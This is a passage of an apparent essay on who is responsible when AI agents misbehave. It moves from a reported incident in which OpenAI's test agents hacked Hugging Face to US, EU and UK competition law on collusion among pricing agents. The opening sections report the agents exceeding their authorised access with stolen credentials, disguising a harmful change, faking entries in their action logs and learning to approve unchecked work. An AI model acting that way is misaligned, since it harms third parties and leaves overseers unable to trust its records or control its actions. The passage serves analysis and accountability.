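Some agents may still have mattered more than others. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before the discovery of 11 July, and over 90 per cent afterwards. The discovery clearly affected when the attack grew, but nobody knows whether another agent would have made the same discovery a day later. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the leading coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, but so many ordinary participants stopped with them that nobody knows how much the coordinators' stopping contributed to the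 end of the attack.

Researchers could do better with an experiment in which they copy the agents' environment, remove one agent, and run it again, much as Tran and Yu copied a running market and changed one seller's price. Outsiders can't run this experiment for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it.

### The agents' stated reasoning

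The transcripts are unusually good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Many agents wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent called the activity malicious and declined to join. Another held back from deleting or restarting the company's servers but kept using login details it had no right to use.

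There is little sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The apparent lack of malice is a reason to judge the conduct less harshly, but it doesn't make the access accidental. A burglar who breaks in to read a letter doesn't want to break things either, but he still knows that he shouldn't be there.

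Even the aim of the attack is easy to misread from actions alone, because an agent could search the same datasets for either the scorer or the test's solutions. Hugging Face's investigators, who saw only actions, thought the agent was looking for solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main target was the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30 per cent.

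The agents' reasoning is more believable because they seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore it. They were less honest in the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain entries they faked. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR would have been less likely to find better ones.

Agents can also excuse one another's actions. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. An AI analyst that METR used to review the case suggested that this was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it, though none of them had the authority to do so.

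Investigators will often learn less from an agent's stated reasoning than they did here. In the DeepSeek-R1 pricing runs, another model could not determine from the reasoning whether an agent had been pushed towards collusion or competition.

### The prompt and the training

Nothing in OpenAI's prompt suggests that the company wanted an attack, and the prompt prohibited the shortcuts that the agents were trying to take. But a prompt doesn't show what an operator expected or was prepared to risk. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and reduced the safeguards. These decisions affected what the agents could do, but they don't appear in the prompt.

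The training is harder to examine because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The Decoder reports that METR has separately called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

Even a full investigation might not find anyone who wanted the agents to cheat. If a developer rewards agents for passing tests, training strengthens any behaviour that leads to a pass, which can include cheating. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which two agents check each other's work under a rule to reject anything that comes without a complete record. The record is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject the work. But the work is correct 87 per cent of the time, so the agent is usually told that its verdict was wrong.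 The agents learn to break the rule and approve work they haven't checked, even though the feedback is accurate and nobody lies.

### Who controlled what

A company can be responsible for harm it did not intend if it controlled the risk and could have reduced it. Several parties controlled part of the risk here. ExploitGym included tasks that could not be solved. The supplier of the shared system had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. Hugging Face had security flaws. But OpenAI developed the models, ran the evaluation, operated the agents, and chose the test, the shared system and the safeguards. The responsible company is therefore much easier to identify than the responsible agent.

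OpenAI also had warnings. On 26 June, agents gained full control of the shared system, which they were using to exchange messages. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations and installed a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

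These warnings are central to a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had described the attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description is compatible with the state's argument, because a company can foresee an attack that it neither wants nor directs.

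The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had reported 27 such incidents publicly, according to International Business Times UK, which adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that, for the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for every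 violation. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The public-interest law group LASST had already sued OpenAI in September. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Taken literally, this goes further than California's argument, because it would make a company responsible for its agents' conduct even if the company had been careful. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

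A coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

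### A pricing agent told only to maximise profit

If two shops each tell an agent to maximise profit and prices settle well above the competitive level, causation is simpler than in the Hugging Face attack, because either agent could bring prices down by undercutting the other. Causation is less clear with more sellers. Judging by Lee's price leaders, the model that sets a high price can matter more than the models that follow it, even if the followers earn more.

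The agent's reasoning may contain some evidence of intent, such as the plans to avoid price wars that Fish and colleagues found. But such a plan can also reflect ordinary caution, and the agent's owner may never have read it.

An investigator can learn even less from the prompt. It is evidence of the owner's intent only if owners who want collusion are more likely to write it than owners who don't. If 100 of 1,000 shop owners want their agents to collude, and all 1,000 write "maximise profit", reading the prompt leaves the probability that an owner wants collusion at 10 per cent. If 30 of those 100 add "avoid price wars", and so do 27 of the other 900, an owner who used that phrase has a 30 in 57 chance of wanting collusion, or about 53 per cent. The phrase is worth investigating, but it proves little by itself.

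A harmless-looking prompt doesn't prove that the owner is innocent either. Harmless changes of wording can move prices, so an owner could try ten prompts, keep the most profitable, and end up with an agent that colludes, even if no prompt mentioned rivals. The owner might not realise why that agent earned more. An investigator should therefore ask for the discarded prompts and their test results, and find out what the owner did after noticing that rivals' prices had risen too. Keeping an agent after a warning that it colludes is better evidence of intent than a general instruction to make money.

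Responsibility for a pricing agent is more divided than it was at OpenAI. One company trains the model, another may sell the pricing software, the shop sets the goal, and the marketplace decides which prices sellers can see. The shop gets the extra profit and can switch the agent off, which is a good reason to consider its responsibility first. But a small shop may have no access to the prompt or the data that its supplier uses. The supplier can then test the agent more easily than the shop can, especially if it can see that many of its customers' prices are rising together.

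### Firms that meant no harm

OpenAI says California has singled it out. A related but broader objection is that the law may reach too far and punish firms that meant no harm. Nobody can predict everything that thousands of agents will do. Testing can find dangerous abilities before release, but a company that faces penalties whenever a test goes wrong may test less and disclose less. METR's investigators write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about the published text. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it.

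A rule against high prices risks punishing mistakes as well as collusion. Lee's four GPT sellers, for example, overpriced without gaining from it, but the rule would treat them as a successful cartel.

But a firm that meant no harm may still have been careless. A common way to judge this is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a shop can test its pricing agent for 5,000 dollars, and collusion would cost customers 200,000 dollars. If the shop has reason to put the probability of collusion at 10 per cent, the expected harm is 20,000 dollars and skipping the test is careless. If it has no reason to put the probability above 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is at most 200 dollars and skipping the test is reasonable. A warning can make skipping the test careless by raising the probability that a sensible firm would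 assume.

By that standard, OpenAI has a weaker excuse for what happened after the 4 July outage than it would have had for a first escape. The objection is stronger for a shop that buys ordinary pricing software and sees no sign of a problem. Courts could also distinguish between remedies. Ordering a firm to change an agent or return the extra profit can be fair when the firm made an honest mistake, while a fine is easier to justify if the firm knew of the risk or ignored it. In competition cases, this question arises only after an authority has found prohibited conduct, which in the United States usually means an agreement.

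### Records of who deployed which agent

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported the matter to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had not come forward, finding the source could have taken much longer.

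Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, should have an identifier. People dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information linked to it. One of their reasons is that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. For collusion cases, a useful record would include the principal, the operator, the model version, the prompt, the tools and the agent's start and stop times. A competition authority could then check whether rival shops used the same model or supplier, which is nearly impossible to tell from prices.

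The agents that attacked Hugging Face invented a small part of such a system. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted the keys that others needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. The signatures showed which messages came from the same agent, but not who had deployed it, because nobody outside the group had vouched for the keys. At least one agent also trusted a signature without checking it.

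A deployment record needs someone to vouch for it, and the agents must not be able to change it. Luo and colleagues mention signed tool outputs and logs that permit additions but no deletions as ways to make evidence checkable. By the time OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR therefore can't rule out that they altered the messages, though it thinks this unlikely.

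Publishing full records would expose trade secrets such as prompts and pricing data, so a public register should probably contain little more than an identifier and a contact. Investigators could request the rest. An identifier also helps only if the agent presents it. A criminal would leave it out, and even a lawful company's agent could act under someone else's name, as OpenAI's agents did when they logged in to Hugging Face with other people's credentials.

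## United States law and the need for an agreement

Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main United States law against cartels, in 1890. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints. A claimant therefore has to show that separate firms made an agreement and that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

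The second part is easy to prove when competitors have agreed to fix prices or divide a market. Courts treat such agreements as illegal per se, meaning they don't ask whether prices rose or whether the firms had a good reason. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The claimant has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, and the firms can answer that it had benefits. The claimant can then reply that the firms could have achieved those benefits with less harm.

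The difficulty with pricing agents is the requirement of an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. It described tacit collusion as a process by which a few firms in effect share monopoly power because they recognise their common interest in high prices. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, repeated the point in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), a case about pricing software (full text on FindLaw). Firms may watch their competitors and knowingly match their conduct, as long as they have not agreed to do so.

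One reason for the rule is that an order against tacit collusion would be hard to write. A court can forbid two petrol stations from discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order each to ignore the other's sign when setting its price.

The rule also affects what a claimant needs at the start of a lawsuit. In *Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct with a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough. A court will dismiss a weaker complaint, usually before the claimant can demand the defendants' internal records. If two shops use LLM agents, customers can see the shops' prices but not the messages between the agents. Those messages would be the best evidence of an agreement, but customers usually cannot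 demand them until they have alleged other facts that make an agreement plausible.

### How courts infer an agreement

Cartel members rarely sign a contract, so courts also accept indirect evidence. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, a case about rent software, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described two ways to infer an agreement (*Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

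One way to prove an agreement is to show that firms accepted an invitation to join a common plan. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors without direct evidence that they had agreed with one another. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan needed everyone's cooperation, and each took part.

The other way to prove an agreement is to show parallel conduct together with "plus factors", facts that are hard to explain unless the firms had agreed. Examples are a shared motive to conspire, a lot of communication between the firms, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its competitors did the same.

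Conduct against self-interest is weaker evidence of an agreement when an LLM agent sets the price. A seller that could earn more today by undercutting may keep its price high without an agreement because it expects its rival to retaliate. An LLM agent may also price badly, as Lee's four GPT sellers did when they charged more than a monopolist would. A court that saw human managers do this might suspect a secret deal, but with agents it would first have to rule out a mistake.

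### RealPage: how the software set rents

The best-known American case about pricing software is against RealPage, a Texas company that is the largest US provider of software for recommending apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the later settlement to the court and describes what the government thought was wrong.

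Two of RealPage's products, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Much of this data came directly from the software that landlords used to manage their buildings.

RealPage used such data in two stages. It first trained models to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat and how likely an existing tenant was to renew. When a landlord ran the software, the software combined these predictions with other data, including data from competing buildings, and recommended a rent. Landlords could set the software to accept its own recommendations automatically.

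The department alleged that some features also pushed rents up. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling.

Suppose, for example, that the floor is 1,800 dollars and the ceiling is 2,200, and that the model's own estimate is 1,700 half the time and 2,300 the other half. If the software raises every 1,700 to 1,800 but leaves every 2,300 alone, its recommendations average 2,050, compared with 2,000 for the model's estimates.

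### The government's theory and the settlement

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged two kinds of agreement between RealPage and the landlords, one to share and use confidential data and the other to use software that they knew was designed to align their prices. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, so this was a hub-and-spoke arrangement with RealPage as the hub. The theory does not require a meeting at which landlords chose a rent, although the department also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. The department separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent software, alleging that honest suppliers could not match its store of confidential data.

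RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are these:

| Subject | What RealPage has to do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Use confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Local detail | Train existing models on areas no smaller than a state, and new ones only on the whole country |
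| Price limits | Let rents go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling; the landlord chooses the percentage |
| Accepting recommendations | Let each landlord set its own terms for automatic acceptance, and offer no reward for accepting |
| User meetings | Hold no discussions of pricing strategies or of trends based on confidential data |

The exceptions exist mainly for practical reasons. A new building may have too little history for the software to work, so RealPage can use data from another owner's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area. It can't use the same data for two owners in the same area.

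A monitor chosen by the government will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, and the Justice Department can inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, or four if the department decides it is no longer needed. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026, though the accompanying summary calls the approval preliminary. LivCor, one of the landlords, settled soon afterwards. The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), filed in June, contains no finding or admission of liability. A federal judge then issued it as a final judgment, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The settlements change how the two companies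 behave but leave open whether the government's theory would have won at trial.

Some critics thought the settlement didn't go far enough, including one quoted in Common Dreams who called it a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Legally, using public data to set rents is price fixing only if the landlords have agreed to do it. The criticism has some economic force, because the agents in several simulated markets reached supracompetitive prices when prices were all they could see of their rivals. The settlement stops landlords from pooling confidential data through RealPage, but their software can still track advertised rents.

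### Hotels that used the same software

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, visitors to Las Vegas sued several hotels that used Cendyn's software to price their rooms. The hotels gave Cendyn confidential data on prices and occupancy, and according to the complaint Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations. But the visitors did not allege that Cendyn pooled the data by using one hotel's to advise another. The hotels had also started using the software at different times, from 2004 to about 2014, which makes a joint decision less likely.

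The visitors originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. The trial court dismissed this claim for lack of facts, and the visitors dropped it on appeal. Their remaining argument was that each hotel's contract with Cendyn was itself an agreement, and that the contracts together had raised prices.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected the visitors' claim. It accepted that a software licence is an agreement, but found that these licences did not restrain competition between the hotels. Each hotel could still ignore the advice, hire another adviser and undercut the others. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what their guests like. The hotels may all respond by offering later check-out times and charging for them, but they still have an incentive to compete. The judges also thought that the visitors' rule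 might force a hotel to defend its room prices in court because it had hired a painter.

A painter is a poor comparison because painters don't recommend prices. The research firm is closer, but it doesn't tell each hotel what to charge. An adviser that does can take into account what it will tell the hotel next door. Whether such advice weakens competition is a question of fact. The American Antitrust Institute raises a related legal objection in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*. The institute argues that courts must test every such agreement under the rule of reason, and that the ruling exempts a common practice from this test even though experts agree that the practice can raise prices.

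The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The ruling therefore remains in force in the Ninth Circuit but is not binding in the rest of the country.

The ruling is also limited by the opinion's footnotes. The judges write that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and that hotels could still be liable if they agreed with each other to follow non-binding recommendations. They also leave open whether a firm restrains trade when it lets a third party set its prices and binds itself to accept them. That question matters for LLM agents because a shop that lets an agent set its prices may never look at them. But the shop has not bound itself if it can overrule the agent or switch it off.

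### Duffy v. Yardi

*Duffy v. Yardi* had the opposite result. Renters sued Yardi, a supplier of rent software, and ten landlords. In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case. At this stage he had to assume that the renters' allegations were true. They alleged that Yardi used each landlord's confidential data to recommend rents to that landlord's competitors, and the Las Vegas visitors had made no similar allegation.

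Judge Lasnik thought this supported an agreement in both of the indirect ways. Yardi had advertised its software as a way to get rents above the market level, and existing customers had praised it for removing the fear of being undercut. Together these amounted to an invitation, which new customers accepted when they signed up. The exchange of data was also a plus factor. Giving away confidential prices helps a landlord's competitors, so a landlord has a reason to do it only if it expects their data to improve its own recommendations. Raising rents regardless of how many flats stood empty was another plus factor, because it would hurt a landlord whose competitors kept their rents down.

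Judge Lasnik also held that the alleged scheme would be illegal per se. A federal judge in Tennessee, hearing private lawsuits against RealPage, had found it plausible that there was an agreement but chose the rule of reason, partly because economists had not yet studied this way of fixing prices enough. Judge Lasnik disagreed, reasoning that competitors may not fix prices, whatever method they use. Under the rule of reason, unlike the per se rule, renters must also prove that the software substantially harmed competition in a defined market.

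An allegation can survive a motion to dismiss and still turn out to be false. In October 2025, a California court ruled for Yardi in *Mach v. Yardi*, a separate case about the same software. Inside Class Actions reports that evidence Yardi produced was critical, and that this was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. Yardi (2025) says that its software does not, and by design cannot, use clients' confidential prices to make recommendations.

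If the same evidence persuades Judge Lasnik, *Duffy* will look much more like *Gibson*, which his court must follow. *Duffy* was still going in March 2026. The renters were opposing Yardi's request for an early ruling, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. The judge dismissed landlords from other states because his court had no jurisdiction over them. Multifamily Dive reports that Yardi and the landlords with ties to Washington state remained.

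### California's AB 325

California and New York are among the states that have passed laws on shared pricing software. California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. The state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight warned petrol companies that the law might affect how they set prices (*Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026*, 2025).

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The data need not be confidential. On a literal reading, two shops whose agents run on the same LLM and read competitors' posted prices may be using a common pricing algorithm.

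That alone is not illegal. AB 325 prohibits using or supplying such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already unlawful. It also prohibits using or supplying one while coercing someone else to adopt the recommended price, even without a conspiracy. The law doesn't define coercion. A marketplace that hid the listings of sellers who ignored its suggested prices might be an example.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under the Cartwright Act, California's competition law, now has to show only that an agreement is plausible. It need not contain facts that tend to rule out independent action. This applies to every Cartwright Act claim, whether or not it involves software. The change matters more in California's own courts than in federal court, where Judge Lasnik applied much the same standard in *Duffy*. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing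 Algorithms* describes the change as a lower pleading standard and adds that a companion law, SB 763, introduced civil penalties and raised the maximum criminal penalties.

Legislators did not intend the law to cover pricing software that a firm reserves for its own use. According to an official analysis of the bill, quoted by Paul Weiss, businesses that use their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". The law might or might not cover an agent that a shop builds for itself on a rented LLM, depending on whether a court considers the shop's software or the underlying model.

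### New York's law on rents

New York's law covers only housing but goes further. It applies to software that collects data on rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the data, and recommends rents or other terms to a landlord, which the law calls a "coordinating function". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) treats a landlord that sets rents based on such recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard, as having made an unlawful agreement. Companies that knowingly or recklessly help landlords not to compete, for instance by licensing such software to them, also break the law.

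Landlords' use of the software's recommendations counts as the agreement, so a renter doesn't have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. The renter still has to show what the software did and that the landlord knew or was reckless. Renters who win can recover their lawyers' fees and three times their loss, according to HGAR's *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools*.

RealPage sued New York's attorney general in November 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It argues that a software recommendation is advice, and that banning advice violates the constitutional right to free speech. The state argues that such software can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow, according to Multifamily Dive. The state has asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the two sides were still arguing over dismissal in March 2026, according to Law360's *RealPage,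 Inc. v. James*. If RealPage won, other states would find it harder to write laws that ban recommendations without requiring proof of a conspiracy.

### The federal agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, have taken a broader view than the Ninth Circuit of when using pricing software breaks Section 1. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes court filings in which the agencies argued that competitors can break Section 1 by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if they charge different final prices. The agencies also argued that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct such as signing up with the same supplier, can be enough without a direct agreement between the competitors.

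In 2026 the Justice Department obtained the LivCor judgment and the approval of its RealPage settlement. The department says the principle behind that settlement is that firms should not price using insight from "their competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data". This is a clear warning to suppliers whose pricing agents learn from all their customers at once, but it doesn't cover agents that only watch public prices.

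The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act without proof of an agreement. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. The FTC has used it against firms that invited a competitor to fix prices, even though the competitor did not accept. Parallel pricing is harder to challenge under Section 5. In 1984 an appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of petrol additives, whose separate practices had made it easier to keep prices alike. The court required evidence that the firms had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason.

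A shop owner who tried ten prompts and knowingly kept the one that led rivals' agents to stop competing might meet that test, but one who wrote "maximise profit" and never checked the results probably would not. Even a successful case would do little for customers, because they can't sue under Section 5 and the FTC generally can't fine a firm for a first violation.

### Agents that write to each other

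Suppose that two shops' agents write "let us hold this price" to each other and then do so, without either owner knowing. If two sales managers had written the messages, they would be direct evidence of an agreement, and nobody would need plus factors. The agreement would be illegal per se, even if it had hardly raised prices or one side had soon undercut the other, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending-machine contest. The owners' ignorance would not be a defense for the companies. In a 1972 case, the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction over the conduct of a purchasing agent who had acted against company instructions.

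An LLM agent is not an employee, though. Section 1 applies to agreements between persons or businesses, and the law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, so the agreement would have to be between the two owners. In *Duffy*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington used a standard definition of agreement, "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Owners who have never seen the messages can reasonably say they made no such commitment.

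Contract law offers an argument for holding the shops to what their agents agreed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract for their users even if no person was aware of what the programs did. If an agent's message can commit a shop to buying 1,000 cans of cola, it would be odd if the shop could disown a message about the price of the cans. But this rule exists so that people can rely on automated orders, and nobody is entitled to rely on a promise to fix prices. A court could accept or reject the argument. It would probably be more willing to order the shops to stop than to punish them, since a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act requires proof of intent.

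The owners' legal position gets much worse once they learn that their agents are colluding. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court stressed that the distributors had renewed the arrangement after learning that the others had joined. An owner who discovers the collusion by reading the agents' messages and leaves its agent running has done something similar. Owners therefore have a reason not to read the messages, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

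Customers would still find it hard to sue. The Justice Department can demand the agents' logs during an investigation, but customers usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can get the logs, with nothing to show except similar prices. The case that is easiest to prove from the logs may therefore never start unless an agency investigates or an employee or one of the shops comes forward.

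### Agents that never exchange a word

Suppose the agents only watch each other's prices, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, and settle well above the competitive price. Under *Brooke Group* this is lawful tacit collusion. A note in which one agent plans to avoid a price war doesn't change that, because a human manager may lawfully make the same plan alone. The shops have a common motive, but they have exchanged no messages or confidential data. Renting the same model is also lawful under *Gibson*, at least in the Ninth Circuit, as long as each shop chose it independently.

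Competitors that never speak to each other can still be found to have an agreement, because they can send messages through their prices. In the 1990s the Justice Department accused several airlines of negotiating fares through the codes and ticket dates they entered in a shared computer system, and the airlines settled. Two agents that used the last digits of their prices as a code would be doing much the same, and a court could treat the code as communication if an investigator deciphered it.

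How the owners came to use the agents can also matter. Suppose a supplier advertises an agent that never starts a price war, and the supplier tells every shop in town which of its competitors have signed up. The shops' customers could argue, as in *Duffy*, that each shop accepted an invitation to stop competing. The shops would answer that *Gibson* allows a firm to buy a product because its competitors have bought it. The customers would need evidence that the shops relied on each other to join, which would be hard to find without an exchange of data.

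New York's rent law is the one most likely to apply to agents that never communicate. A landlord's own agent might collect advertised rents from two other landlords, analyse them and recommend a rent. Those three steps make up the coordinating function, so the landlord would have made an unlawful agreement without any contact with a competitor. The landlord could reply that reading a public advertisement is not collecting data "from" another landlord, or that an agent which sets the rent itself recommends nothing. The law covers only homes, so it would not apply to a New York shop that used the same agent to price drinks.

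## European Union and United Kingdom law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, much as Section 1 of the Sherman Act does. Unlike Section 1, it also expressly prohibits "concerted practices". Chapter I of the United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words for trade within the UK. British courts still generally follow decisions the EU's Court of Justice made before the end of 2020, though they have some room to depart from them.

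Price fixing restricts competition "by object" under both EU and UK law, so an authority doesn't have to prove that prices rose. For less obvious restrictions, it has to show harmful effects.

Both laws bind "undertakings", meaning anyone engaged in economic activity. A shop is an undertaking, but its pricing agent isn't, because the agent has no business of its own. Collusion between two agents can therefore break these laws only through the firms that use them. Agents that collude inside one company, such as a coding agent and an agent that checks its work too leniently, fall outside both laws because a company can't make an agreement with itself.

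### Less than an agreement

The CMA's *Case 50223* (2016), its decision against two poster sellers, collects the case law on agreements and concerted practices. An agreement needs a "concurrence of wills" between at least two parties. It can be spoken or implied, and it needs no means of enforcement. In 1972 the Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition.

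Each firm must decide independently how to act in the market. It may watch its rivals and adapt to them, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans, if the purpose or effect is to distort competition.

Suppose the manager of one petrol station phones another and tells him that she will charge 1.80 a litre from Monday. He listens, says nothing and hangs up. They have made no agreement, but he now knows what she will charge. If he stays in the market, a court will presume that he took the information into account when he set his own price, unless he proves otherwise. In 2009, the Court of Justice held in a case about Dutch mobile-phone companies that a single meeting can be enough for this presumption to apply.

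Similar prices are much weaker evidence of collusion when competitors have had no contact. In 1993, the European Court of Justice annulled most of a European Commission decision against wood pulp producers that had announced similar prices at similar times. It held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Agents that only watch each other's prices therefore have much the same defence in Europe as in the United States. The main difference is that a European authority has to find less contact between competitors.

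### The travel agencies' discount cap

*Eturas* (2016) is the leading case on contact through software. Eturas, a Lithuanian company, licensed an online booking system to travel agencies, which used it to sell holidays on their own websites. According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the company's director emailed at least one agency in August 2009, asking it to vote on cutting the online discount from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator announced a cap of 3 per cent in a message to a mailbox inside the booking system. From 14:00, the system would automatically reduce any higher discount.

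Agencies could still give customers discounts of more than 3 per cent, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight of their websites later advertised a 3 per cent discount.

The Lithuanian competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, and fined all of them except the agency that had reported the scheme. It reasoned that every agency that hadn't objected could assume the others were applying the cap too. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message or barely used the system. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether sending the message was enough to make them liable.

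The Court of Justice held that the presumption of innocence prevents a court from concluding that an agency ought to have known of a message merely because it was sent. A court can presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supports it, but the agency must have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that it never opened that part of the system. If an agency didn't know of the message, the cap in the software alone doesn't make it a participant.

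Agencies that knew of the message and kept using the system without objecting could be taken to have tacitly accepted the cap. An agency could avoid that conclusion by reporting the scheme to the authorities or publicly distancing itself from it. A clear objection to the administrator could be enough, because the agency didn't know who else had received the message. It could also show that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

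The Court of Justice left the facts of each agency's case to the Lithuanian court, which gave its judgment later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017). The law firm Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence* (2026) treats the Court of Justice's ruling as the framework for proving algorithmic coordination.

### The poster sellers' software

The UK's poster case began with decisions made by people. GB eye made posters and supplied them to Trod, an online shop, but both companies sold them on Amazon's UK site. Trod complained that its supplier was undercutting it. In March 2011 GB eye priced less aggressively to ease the dispute, and its Monday orders fell from 416 one week to 231 the next. It then looked for an arrangement that would cost it less.

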